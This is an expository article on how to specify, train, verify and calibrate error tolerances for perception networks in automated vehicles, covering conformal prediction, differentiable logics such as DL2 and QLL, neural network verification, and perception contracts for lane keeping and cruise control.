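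They fine-tuned two camera-based detectors with this loss and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same detectors for just as long with the original loss. The safety score rose from 64.2 to 65.4 for one detector and from 64.1 to 64.8 for the other, and mean average precision also improved slightly. These gains are small, but the effect on planning was larger. In SparseDrive, a network that trains detection and planning together, the new loss cut the collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, though detection accuracy was slightly lower. The test used recordings, so other drivers could not react to the plan, and a collision means that the planned path overlaps a place where another road user was.

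A carmaker whose contract requires boxes to enclose their objects would still have to count how many objects extend outside their boxes, because none of these results measures how often that happens.

### Enlarging the boxes after training

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add a step that enlarges every box it predicts. Cheng and colleagues measured how much each box in the training data would have to grow to enclose its label, then enlarged all future boxes by the largest ratios. In their illustration, every box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

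*Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the IoU is always at least α, enlarging the box around its centre by a factor of (2 − α)/α guarantees enclosure, and no smaller factor does. The worst case is a box that has the right height but covers only a share α of the object's width, starting from one edge. Because the box grows equally on both sides, its width has to increase by twice the missing part. The factor is 3 for an IoU of 0.5, 1.86 for 0.7 and 1.22 for 0.9. The shifted box in the table needs a factor of only 1.2, but an engineer who knows only its IoU of 0.82 has to use 1.44.

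The worst case is rare. For cars in simulated images with an IoU of at least 0.5, the largest enlargement factor that Schuster and colleagues measured was 2.26 and the average was 1.08. They also show that a planner's own margin can replace some or all of the enlargement. If the IoU never falls below 0.9, a planner that keeps 82 centimetres away from every box needs no enlargement for cars. However, a minimum IoU on all future images is itself a guarantee about the network that needs evidence.

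### Conformal prediction

The largest ratio in the training data doesn't say how often a new object will need more. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the early 2000s, does. For a detector it works as follows:

1. Run the trained detector on n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration data.
2. For each example, record the margin that the box would need on every side to enclose the object.
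3. Sort the margins from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Enlarge every future box by q on each side.

The method then guarantees

P(the enlarged box encloses the object) ≥ 1 − ε

With 999 examples and ε = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest margin. If the next object comes from the same source as the 999, the margin it needs is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is at most q is at least 99%. This holds for any network, though a bad one will need a large q. If the position in step 3 is greater than n, the method gives no finite margin. A failure rate of one in a million would therefore require at least 999,999 examples.

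The allowed error rate also has to apply to the whole box. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) calibrated each of the four sides separately and allowed each to fail in 10% of cases. These failures can add up to 40%, so the method guarantees that only 60% of objects are fully enclosed. On three driving datasets, the measured share was 72 to 75%. To guarantee 90% for the whole box, each side may fail in only 2.5% of cases. They also scaled the margin added to each side by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty, so that easy objects got smaller margins. On KITTI, this raised the average IoU of the enlarged boxes from 75% to 80% but lowered the share of enclosed objects from 75% to 72%, still above the guaranteed 60%.

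All of this requires future data to resemble the calibration data. Formally, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling calibration and future examples together would make no statistical difference. Weather easily breaks this assumption. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used a related method to choose the confidence above which a detector reports an object, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28 to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but this requires the car to identify the current condition, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

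Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a thousand frames from ten drives may provide little more evidence than ten examples. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested limits on the share of wrong detections that a lidar system accepts. When they counted recordings instead of frames, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough independent data to show that the system met any of these limits.

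The planner can break the assumption too, because larger boxes change where the vehicle drives and so what its sensors see. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Perceive With Confidence*, using a four-legged robot that walked between chairs. For each calibration room, they recorded the largest margin needed from any sampled viewpoint, so the guarantee applied to the whole room, whatever route the robot took. A target of 85% safe rooms required a margin of 0.73 metres. When they averaged over viewpoints, the same target gave a margin of 0.02 metres, and the robot hit a chair in half of 30 trials. With the larger margin, it stayed safe in 90% of them. A carmaker should therefore state whether a 99% guarantee applies to each image, each object or each drive.

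Margins can't help with objects that the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge. Ries and colleagues calibrate only on objects that the detector found, so their percentages exclude missed objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) adds a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, an image has at least as many predicted boxes as real objects. The guarantee doesn't depend on where the boxes are, so an extra box on empty road can offset a missed pedestrian. An enclosure clause should require a box around every object covered by the assumption, so that a missed object counts as a violation.

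### Limiting the size of the box

A box around the entire road encloses every car on it, so the contract needs a second clause limiting how far the box can extend beyond the object. The contract could require each side of the box to lie between 0 and Δ outside the corresponding side of the object.

This is the same as a symmetric tolerance of Δ/2 around a label that is Δ/2 larger on every side. Engineers could therefore enlarge the labels and train with the tolerance loss from the lane-centre network. A detector whose box sides are off by up to 20 centimetres in either direction needs a margin of 20 centimetres to guarantee enclosure, but some sides will then lie 40 centimetres outside the object. This detector therefore cannot meet a contract with a Δ of 30 centimetres, whatever the margin.

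The width of a lane gives a sense of how much room there is. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane is 0.85 metres from the lane marking on each side. The methods above would give it boxes of very different widths:

| Source of the enlargement | Width of the box | Nearest edge of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosing box from the first example | 2.4 m | 0.65 m from the marking |
| Margin from zero loss, with the tolerances above | 3.0 m | 0.35 m from the marking |
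| One box around all overlapping predictions (60% wider) | 3.2 m | 0.25 m from the marking |
| Margin of the walking robot (0.73 m per side) | 3.46 m | 0.12 m from the marking |
| Worst-case factor for an IoU of 0.5 | 6.0 m | 1.15 m inside the next lane |

The 6-metre box would overlap the path of a 2-metre-wide vehicle in the middle of the next lane by 30 centimetres, so that vehicle would brake or swerve whenever it tried to pass, even though the detected car was not in its way. Even the 3.46-metre box would cross the lane marking if the detected car drove slightly off centre.

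The size clause is also a safety requirement, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. A box that cuts off part of a pedestrian is still usually a worse error than one that is too large. Cheng's 2020 paper treats false alarms as a safety matter only for driver-assistance systems such as emergency braking, where the human driver remains responsible, and as a performance matter for more automated vehicles. That distinction is hard to defend, because the driver behind has no more time to stop when the car in front is automated.

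Reducing misses also produces false alarms, where the detector draws a box around nothing. To stay within the 20% limit at night, Taylor and colleagues had to accept between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use. They propose stating explicitly how many false alarms, λ, a carmaker will accept to avoid one missed object. The detector should then keep every box whose estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 9, it should keep every box with a probability of at least 10%. They have not yet combined this rule with a guarantee on misses.

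None of these papers measures how often enlarged boxes make a car brake unnecessarily. Engineers could measure this by running the planner twice on the same recordings, once with the enlarged boxes and once with accurately labelled ones, and counting the extra braking events. They could use the result to choose Δ, probably with a different value for each side of the box, because extra width can block the next lane while extra length at the far end of a car ahead has almost no effect.

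## Turning written specifications into loss functions

Cheng and Liao designed each of their losses by hand for one guarantee. Property-driven training automates this step. Engineers write the guarantee as a logical formula, and software translates the formula into a loss. After training, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network satisfies the same formula. If this worked for a perception network, the contract would serve as both the training objective and the acceptance test.

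### From a formula to a loss

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating formulas into numbers that training can reduce. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed one of the first designed for neural networks. Its main rules are:

- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b).
- "A and B" becomes loss(A) + loss(B).
- "A or B" becomes loss(A) × loss(B).

Losses cannot be negative, so the sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, while their product is zero if either is zero.

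The tolerance contract is a single comparison, |prediction − label| ≤ Δ. The first rule turns it into max(0, |prediction − label| − Δ), which is the excess from the lane-centre network. Squaring the excess and averaging over the training examples gives Cheng's tolerance loss.

Suppose a network locates both lane markings, and the contract requires each to be within 10 pixels of its label. If the left marking is off by 13 pixels and the right one by 12, the loss is 3 + 2 = 5. The rules also allow clauses in different units, such as a position in pixels and a heading in degrees, but then one pixel over the limit adds as much to the loss as one degree over the limit. Fischer and colleagues warn that when the terms differ greatly in size, the optimiser tends to reduce only one of them. Engineers can give each clause a weight without changing when the total is zero, but a contract rarely contains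 such weights.

The rule for "or" suits contracts that let a component report its own failures. For example, a contract might require a network that estimates distance to be accurate to within 1 metre or mark its output as unreliable. The product of the two losses is zero if the network does either. A network that marked every output as unreliable would also have a loss of zero, so the contract needs another clause limiting how often it may do that.

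### Training and verifying with the same formula

A contract covers more than the training images, so the formula usually starts with "for every input in this region". For images, the region typically contains every version of a training image in which each pixel has changed by at most a small amount ε. Training then works as follows:

1. Search the region around a training image for an input with a high logical loss, by changing the pixels step by step in the direction that raises it.
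2. Compute the logical loss for that input and the ordinary prediction loss for the original image.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the combined loss.

combined loss = prediction loss + λ × highest logical loss found in the region

After training, the verifier either proves that no input in the region violates the formula, finds one that does, or runs out of time. The search in step 1 cannot prove that there are no violations because, unlike Cheng's output ranges, it can miss the worst input.

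Fischer and colleagues initially aim to minimise the probability that the region around an example contains a violation. This is a violation rate in which each region counts as one case. They then replace it with the average loss, which an optimiser can reduce, so the quantity being minimised can again differ from the violation rate.

Training and verifying a network against the same formula is difficult. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports mismatches between what engineers trained for and what they verified, even for simple robustness properties. A property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines in the standard input format for verifiers. Newer languages such as Vehicle let engineers write the formula once and translate it for both training and verification. Verifiers also usually check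 a converted copy of the network and calculate with exact real numbers, whereas the running network rounds them, so a proof about the copy may not hold for the software in the car.

### When a loss is adequate

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for an adequate loss. A low loss must guarantee that the network satisfies the specification, and a network that satisfies it must have a correspondingly low loss. Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero if and only if the formula holds, but Capucci and colleagues call this kind of adequacy "of little use" because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. The theorem also doesn't explain why reducing a loss that stays above zero should make a network satisfy its specification better, although experiments show that it does.

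The lane-centre network that was 10.1 pixels off everywhere supports their criticism, since it violated the contract on every image but had a tiny loss. However, the criticism applies mainly to the average loss. The loss for a single image is often exactly zero, and the prediction then satisfies the formula. An engineer can count such images, but this is the same as counting violations, which requires no differentiable logic.

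### How one clause can hide another

The rule for "and" could take the larger of two clauses' losses instead of adding them. For the two lane markings, the loss would be 3, the worst violation in pixels, which is easier to interpret than a sum. But if the right marking's error falls from 12 pixels to 10, which meets its tolerance, the loss stays at 3. The optimiser gets no signal about the right marking while the left one has the larger violation.

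Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this shadowing. They studied control systems that learn by trial and error, with scores for which higher is better, so their "and" took the minimum rather than the maximum. They showed that no rule for "and" can have all three of these properties:

- Idempotent: repeating a clause changes nothing.
- Associative: the grouping of the clauses doesn't matter.
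- Responsive: improving any clause improves the result.

If a rule for combining losses is associative and idempotent, three clauses with losses of 3, 3 and 2 give the same total as two clauses with losses of 3 and 2, because the first two merge. If the middle clause improves, so that the losses are 3, 2 and 2, the last two merge and the total is unchanged. The rule therefore isn't responsive, since one clause can improve without affecting the total.

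Every differentiable logic therefore lacks at least one desirable property. The maximum lacks responsiveness. Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule is not associative, so the loss can depend on how an engineer groups the clauses. DL2 lacks idempotence, so a requirement that a carmaker repeats in two documents counts twice. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, encoded these logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found and fixed errors in the earlier literature.

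### Quantitative Linear Logic

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Capucci and colleagues developed, also gives up idempotence, but only by a small, known amount. It differs from DL2 in two main ways. The comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, with no cut-off at zero, so a clause that holds with room to spare has a negative loss. "And" becomes a smooth approximation of the maximum:

loss(A and B) = (1/p) × log(e^(p × loss(A)) + e^(p × loss(B)))

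The number p sets the hardness. The larger it is, the closer the result is to the true maximum. Repeating a clause adds (log 2)/p to the loss. For the two lane markings, the rules compare as follows, where the weight is the amount by which the loss falls per unit when a clause improves slightly:

| Rule for "and" | Loss for 3 and 2 | Weight of the left marking | Weight of the right marking | Loss for 3 and 3 |
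|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 (sum) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Maximum | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 3.31 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.69 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.14 |

With p = 5, the right marking does get a signal, but a very weak one.

QLL has an odd consequence for the tolerance contract. "Within Δ of the label" consists of two comparisons, since the prediction must be neither too high nor too low. Writing e for the prediction minus the label, QLL translates them into

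(1/p) × log(e^(p × e) + e^(−p × e)) − Δ

where the large e in each power is the usual constant 2.718. Δ appears only as a constant that the formula subtracts at the end, so it has no influence on the direction of training. The rest is close to the plain absolute error, except near zero. For a contract with one tolerance, QLL thus leads back to an ordinary loss, and Δ only determines where that loss crosses zero. If the contract has several tolerances, they do affect training, because QLL gives the most weight to the output that exceeds its own tolerance by the most.

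The adequacy theorem of Capucci and colleagues gives every value of the loss a logical meaning. They define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula, for one labelled example and one input, as e^(−loss). Losses of 3, 0 and −3 therefore correspond to degrees of about 0.05, 1 and 20. They prove that this degree equals the degree to which the formula is provable in QLL, where proofs have numerical strengths instead of being either valid or invalid. A lower loss therefore means a higher degree of satisfaction for any hardness p.

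A carmaker still needs to know whether the output is within the tolerance. If a formula contains only "and", a loss of zero or less for an input means that every clause holds for that input, because the smooth maximum is never smaller than the true maximum. This guarantee fails for "or". With p = 1, two alternatives that each miss their limit by 0.1 give a combined loss of −0.59, although neither holds. The average loss over many images is even less informative, because negative losses on some images can cancel out violations on others. This can't happen in DL2, where no loss is below zero.

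The theorem also covers only propositional formulas, which combine a finite number of statements about the network's output for a given input. It doesn't cover phrases such as "for every input in this region", which refer to infinitely many inputs. A contract needs such phrases because its guarantee has to hold for every input that satisfies the assumption. Training handles them outside the logic, by searching for an input that violates the specification. Capucci and colleagues intend to extend QLL to cover them.

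### Experiments on small images

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) compared QLL with DL2, Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule, four fuzzy logics (older systems with degrees of truth between 0 and 1) and training without a formula. Most tests used 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or of clothes and shoes (Fashion-MNIST). For each method, they trained a small network five times from different random starting points. They then gave the verifier Marabou 30 seconds per case to check the formula around each image in a random subset of the test data.

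The table gives the percentage of cases in which Marabou proved the formula, with the standard deviation across the five runs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Requirement | Images | Largest pixel change | QLL | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class keeps the highest score | MNIST | 0.2 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 10.4 ± 21.6 |
| The correct class keeps the highest score | Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 23.2 ± 9.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
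| No footwear class outscores the correct clothing class, or the reverse | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 31.0 ± 19.0 |
| The correct class's score stays above a fixed threshold | MNIST | 0.1 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 24.2 ± 10.3 |
| The correct class's score stays above a fixed threshold | Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 |

QLL did better in every row, but the size of each gap is uncertain. In the first row, the difference is about two and a half standard errors. QLL's 97.4% comes from p = 1, the best of four settings. With p = 5, the setting used for the other QLL figures in the table, the result was 87.2 ± 12.3%. QLL also reduced accuracy somewhat. On the clothing and footwear task, its network with p = 1 classified 84.4% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.9% for DL2.

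The last two rows matter most for tolerance contracts. Their requirement has only one clause, so the rule for "and" isn't used, and Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic scored exactly the same as QLL. DL2 differs only in cutting the loss off at zero, so the comparison tests the effect of that cut-off, and DL2 did badly. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that once the loss is zero, the search for nearby violations has no direction to follow. They also think that a loss without the cut-off combines better with the prediction loss. Cheng's tolerance loss has the same cut-off, so this is evidence against pairing it with such a search, although results for class scores may not carry over to lane positions.

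The experiments also show that testing by attack can be misleading. On the clothing and footwear requirement, an attack using the DL2 loss found violations in the DL2-trained networks for only 0.2% of the images. Marabou found violations in about 32% of its cases and left another 37% undecided. A supplier who tests a network with the loss used to train it may therefore greatly overestimate how well it meets the contract.

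More complicated formulas proved harder. Flinkow and colleagues required a network given photographs of dice to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, a rule that needs both "and" and "or". QLL reached 14.7 ± 10.3% and DL2 reached 3.2 ± 3.0%.

### A controller for a gliding drone

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a network with a numerical output. The network steers a simulated glider, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, along a straight descending line. It has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. From six numbers that describe the glider's speed, angle and position, it computes where to put the centre of mass, on a scale from 0.181 to 0.193.

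The table shows the share of cases in which an attack found no violation, and how much DL2 training increased the network's ordinary error.

| Requirement | Without formula | With DL2 | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: output at least 0.187, to pitch down | 34.4% | 98.4% | 1.8 times as large |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 0% | 95.3% | 2.9 times as large |
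| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: output at most 0.187, to pitch up | 0% | 95.3% | 3.4 times as large |
| Close to the line: small input changes have limited effect | 0% | 71.9% | 5.1 times as large |

The second requirement is a tolerance contract, which requires the output to stay within 0.003 of 0.187. Training with the formula clearly helped the network meet it, but the evidence is limited. Flinkow and colleagues attacked the drone network but did not formally verify it, and they did not report how much the results varied across runs. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so the test probably covered only 64 cases.

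The paper's overview of DL2 also swaps the rules for "and" and "or". The software must have used the correct rules. If it had multiplied the terms instead of adding them, the loss for the second requirement would always have been zero, because no output is both below 0.184 and above 0.19, and the network would have learned nothing from that requirement. This mistake is easy to make when people translate formulas by hand.

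The larger errors suggest that the formula and the data conflict. When trained without the formula, the network followed its training data closely but violated the third requirement on every random input from the relevant region. Either the data contradict the requirement or they contain little from that region. The logical loss only changes the balance between fitting the data and satisfying the formula, and an engineer still has to find out which of them is wrong.

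The method also requires the formula's assumption to give a fixed range for each input. "Close to the line" depends on two coordinates, so Flinkow and colleagues had to simplify it. An assumption about traffic can have the same problem. For example, "the gap is shorter than the distance the car travels in two seconds" compares two inputs, so no pair of fixed ranges expresses it exactly.

### From small images to road scenes

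A TuSimple road image has 921,600 pixels, more than a thousand times as many as the 784 in an MNIST image. Flinkow and colleagues describe their QLL experiments as "purely demonstrative" and kept the networks small so that verification would be feasible. Even so, Marabou failed to decide 30% of the cases for QLL in the first row of the table, and verification took almost nine days of computing time.

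Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but someone also has to write the formula. This is possible for the glider because its inputs are physical quantities. The same is true of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers often use to test verifiers. For example, its network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers could write similar formulas for a network that chooses a car's braking force from the distance and relative speed of the car in front.

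A camera network receives only the brightness and colour of pixels, and nobody knows how to write a formula that is true for exactly those images that show a pedestrian. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector and would make the network unnecessary. Defining a concept in terms of the network's outputs is much easier. Fischer and colleagues defined "people" this way, by adding up the probabilities for baby, boy, woman and similar classes, and then required the total to be close to 0 or 1. This approach doesn't work for a contract's assumption, which concerns the network's input.

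Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will encounter in operation, and that small regions around labelled images are the common substitute. Researchers usually write formulas about these regions, unless they use features that a network has learned. With these regions, the labels determine what counts as a pedestrian, including any mistakes the annotator made. A supplier might prove in this way that a detector's boxes still enclose the pedestrians in 500 labelled images after small changes in brightness, but not how often the boxes leave out part of a pedestrian on the road.

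## Lane keeping and cruise control: deriving the tolerance from the vehicle's behaviour

The tolerances described so far came from a purchasing agreement, the imprecision of annotators or a benchmark. Engineers can also calculate a tolerance. They start with a limit the vehicle must not cross, such as the lane marking, and work backwards through the controller to find the largest perception error at which the vehicle is still guaranteed to stay within that limit.

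Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign calls the result a perception contract. It is a map from the true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, to the set of outputs that the perception component may give in that state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set two conditions for it:

- Conformance: whenever the vehicle is in the safe set of states, the network's real output is one of the allowed outputs, in every environment that the contract covers.
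- Correctness: if the vehicle is in the safe set and the controller acts on any allowed output, the vehicle is still in the safe set one step later.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set will then stay there, because each step leads to another safe state. Correctness doesn't involve the network, so a carmaker can check it before a supplier trains the network. Allowing more outputs makes conformance easier but correctness harder.

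### A tolerance for staying in the lane

Take a car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide. When centred, it has R = 0.8 metres of room on each side. A network measures the car's offset y from the lane centre with an error e of at most Δ. At each step, the controller removes a fraction k = 0.25 of the measured offset, while wind and the slope of the road push the car sideways by a distance d of at most w = 0.1 metres:

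new offset = y − k(y + e) + d

In the worst case, the car is already at the edge of its lane, the network underestimates the offset by Δ, and the wind pushes outwards. The car stays in its lane if

(1 − k)R + kΔ + w ≤ R

which gives

Δ ≤ R − w/k = 0.8 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 metres

This limit is exact. If every reading is 0.4 metres too small and every gust blows the same way, a car that starts in the centre drifts towards an offset of 0.8 metres but never passes it. With an error of 0.5 metres, it drifts towards 0.9 metres and crosses the marking on the eighth step.

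At the scale of the highway images in Cheng's lane-centre experiment, 0.4 metres is about 65 pixels, far more than the 10 pixels Cheng used. Even if the labels are off by 10 pixels, the network's output could differ from them by another 55 pixels and stay within 0.4 metres of the true lane centre.

The tolerance depends on the controller as much as on the lane:

| Fraction k corrected per step | Largest allowed error Δ |
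|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 m |
| 0.25 | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 | 0.6 m |
| 1 | 0.7 m |
| 1.5 (overcorrects) | 0.2 m |

If a carmaker halves k to make the steering gentler, the network can make no errors, even though the network itself hasn't changed. The contract therefore has to name the controller used to calculate Δ, and engineers have to recalculate Δ after any update to the steering software. The example leaves out the car's heading and the delay in its steering. With a delay, strong corrections make a car weave, so the best k would be well below 1.

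The calculation also assumes that errors have a hard limit. For random errors, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives a stability condition for the vehicle and an upper bound on its long-run error.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, made a similar calculation for a simulated Tesla Model 3. It is 2.164 metres wide including mirrors, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. Their network outputs a steering angle instead of a lane position, so they converted this room into a steering error. A constant steering error turns the car more and more, and the sideways distance grows with the square of both speed and time:

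largest steering error = 2 × wheelbase × room / (speed² × time²)

With a wheelbase of 3.005 metres, a speed of 20 mph and an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, the tolerance is 0.84 degrees. At 40 mph it would be 0.21 degrees.

Ghalan and colleagues fitted the 1.85 seconds on one simulated road, from the steering error at which the car began to leave its lane, rather than deriving it from physics. They then reused it on another road. On the first road, their pass or fail verdicts would have been the same for any time within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end, but the tolerance changes almost threefold over that range.

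### A tolerance that varies with the situation

A single Δ has to be small enough for the worst position in the lane, although the car in the constructed example can tolerate much larger errors elsewhere. In this table, a positive error means the network places the car too far to the right.

| True position | Errors that keep the car in its lane for the next step |
|---|---|
| Lane centre | −2.8 to +2.8 m |
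| 0.4 m right of centre | −1.6 to +4.0 m |
| 0.8 m right of centre, at the edge | −0.4 to +5.2 m |

At the edge of the lane, the tolerance allows error almost entirely in one direction, as it did for boxes around pedestrians. Requiring only that the car stay in its lane also isn't enough for a usable contract, because it allows such large errors. An error of 2.8 metres would make the controller shift the car sideways by 0.7 metres in one step, so a carmaker would add a tighter limit for comfort.

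*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines the allowed error as any error that keeps the vehicle in the safe set. In one of the paper's simulations, LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road. The error was harmless at low speed but unsafe at higher speed. An output has to be safe at every speed the contract covers, so checking it against the contract catches the mistake even when the car is moving slowly.

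Other driving tasks need varying tolerances too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a detector that misses a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane. The usual recall score counts this the same as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. For networks that plan a route from images and text, *When and How Severely* (2026) finds that a single limit on image noise is too strict for some driving scenarios and too loose for others.

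Astorga and colleagues used software to write such contracts. They divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions and collected 24,144 simulated road images with LaneNet's outputs. In each region, a learning program proposed a rule that covered the safe outputs, and a solver searched for an output that the rule allowed but that would lead out of the safe set. When it found one, the program revised the rule and the solver checked it again. In its most successful setting, the program found a rule for every region. However, one of these rules adds distances in metres to angles in radians and compares the sum with 0.163, which would be hard to negotiate in a purchasing agreement.

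The safety requirement can make the tolerance impossible to meet. Astorga and colleagues at first required the car to reduce its combined position and heading error at every step. Near the centre, where the car is safest, the slightest perception error can put the car on the wrong side of the line, so no real network could meet the requirement there. They then dropped the requirement for cars close to the centre and well aligned.

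### Why conformance is tested and not proved

Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary tools because it concerns only the controller's code and the car's motion. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues did this for a small electric vehicle that used LaneNet. For each small range of positions and headings, they measured the network's typical bias and calculated the largest deviation from that bias that was still safe. They then used a program checker to confirm the result on the controller's code.

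Conformance depends on the camera images, which nobody can describe in a formula, so Astorga and colleagues test it on images for which they know the true state.

Hsieh and colleagues measured the share of LaneNet's outputs that fell within the calculated limits. With the finest division of the lane, this share exceeded 90% in several regions, but in others the limits were too tight for LaneNet to meet. The share was higher when they tested on only one type of road. They warn against reading it as the probability of safe driving, because their test images did not represent driving conditions in the proportions found on real roads.

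### Correcting the network while driving

A perception contract specifies which outputs are allowed for each true state. A moving car has the output but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. The preimage of an output is the set of all true states for which the contract allows that output. In the lane example with Δ = 0.4, a measured offset of 0.3 metres to the right could come from any true offset between 0.1 metres to the left and 0.7 metres to the right.

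The correction has four steps:

1. Find the preimage of the network's output.
2. Discard any states outside the safe set.
3. Pick the riskiest of the remaining states.
4. Let the controller act as if this were the true state.

Suppose a camera measures a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead, and the preimage runs from 24 to 36 metres. The controller then behaves as if the gap were 24 metres. With this correction, a carmaker can accept larger perception errors in exchange for more cautious driving. But if the preimage always included a gap of 5 metres, the car would hardly move.

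Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the preimage always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for the gap, since braking hard enough for a gap of 24 metres is also enough for one of 36. It fails for lane position if risk means distance from the lane centre, as in their illustration, because a car at the right edge and a car at the left edge are equally at risk but have to steer in opposite directions. The correction can still work if the preimage is narrow enough to show which side the car is on.

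They tested the method on cruise control with lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. The object detector YOLO found the car ahead and LaneNet found the lane. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With YOLO and LaneNet, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

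Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to incomplete conformance, because the logs showed true states outside the preimage. They had trained a second neural network to estimate the preimage rather than deriving it from a verified contract, so the safeguard is itself a learned component. The training data were about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving. The network is Bayesian, so its output varies slightly each time it runs, and repeated outputs form a range. On data not used for training, this range contained the true state in 91.2% of cases.

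The results for the three controllers suggest that conformance isn't the whole explanation:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Modified pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |

The networks, roads and weather were the same in each row. With a conformance rate of 91.2%, the preimage probably also missed the true state at times in the 33 successful scenarios, but Miao and colleagues report only on the 12 failures. Some controllers may recover from more misses than others, or keep the car in states where the network makes fewer of them.

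### Combining contracts for several components

Engineers have to combine the contracts of a vehicle's many components. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this with probabilities. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract: a mathematical proof, a series of simulations, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. Each provides a minimum probability that the contract holds. If the perception contract holds in at least 97% of cases and the brake contract in at least 99%, then both hold in at least 96%, because the possible failures add up to at most 4%.

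Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed only for cars above a certain width, and the laser's only when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are within the allowed error, so the middle reading must be too, however wrong the camera is. They proved this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

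The proof covered 35% of the simulated cases, so ScenicProver could use all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the car as a whole for eight hours guaranteed 91.55% at the same confidence, a figure ScenicProver exceeded within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in the wind, ScenicProver guaranteed 99.81% and testing the whole system guaranteed 99.61%, both at 99.9% confidence.

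A guarantee of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one case in 18. More testing could not raise it above 99%, because Vin and colleagues assume only that the brakes perform as specified at least 99% of the time. The simulated camera adds a small random error to the true distance and contains no neural network. The example therefore shows how a carmaker can rely less on a learned component, but not how to establish a contract for one. The guarantees apply to the simulated vehicle under the mix of conditions the engineers specified.

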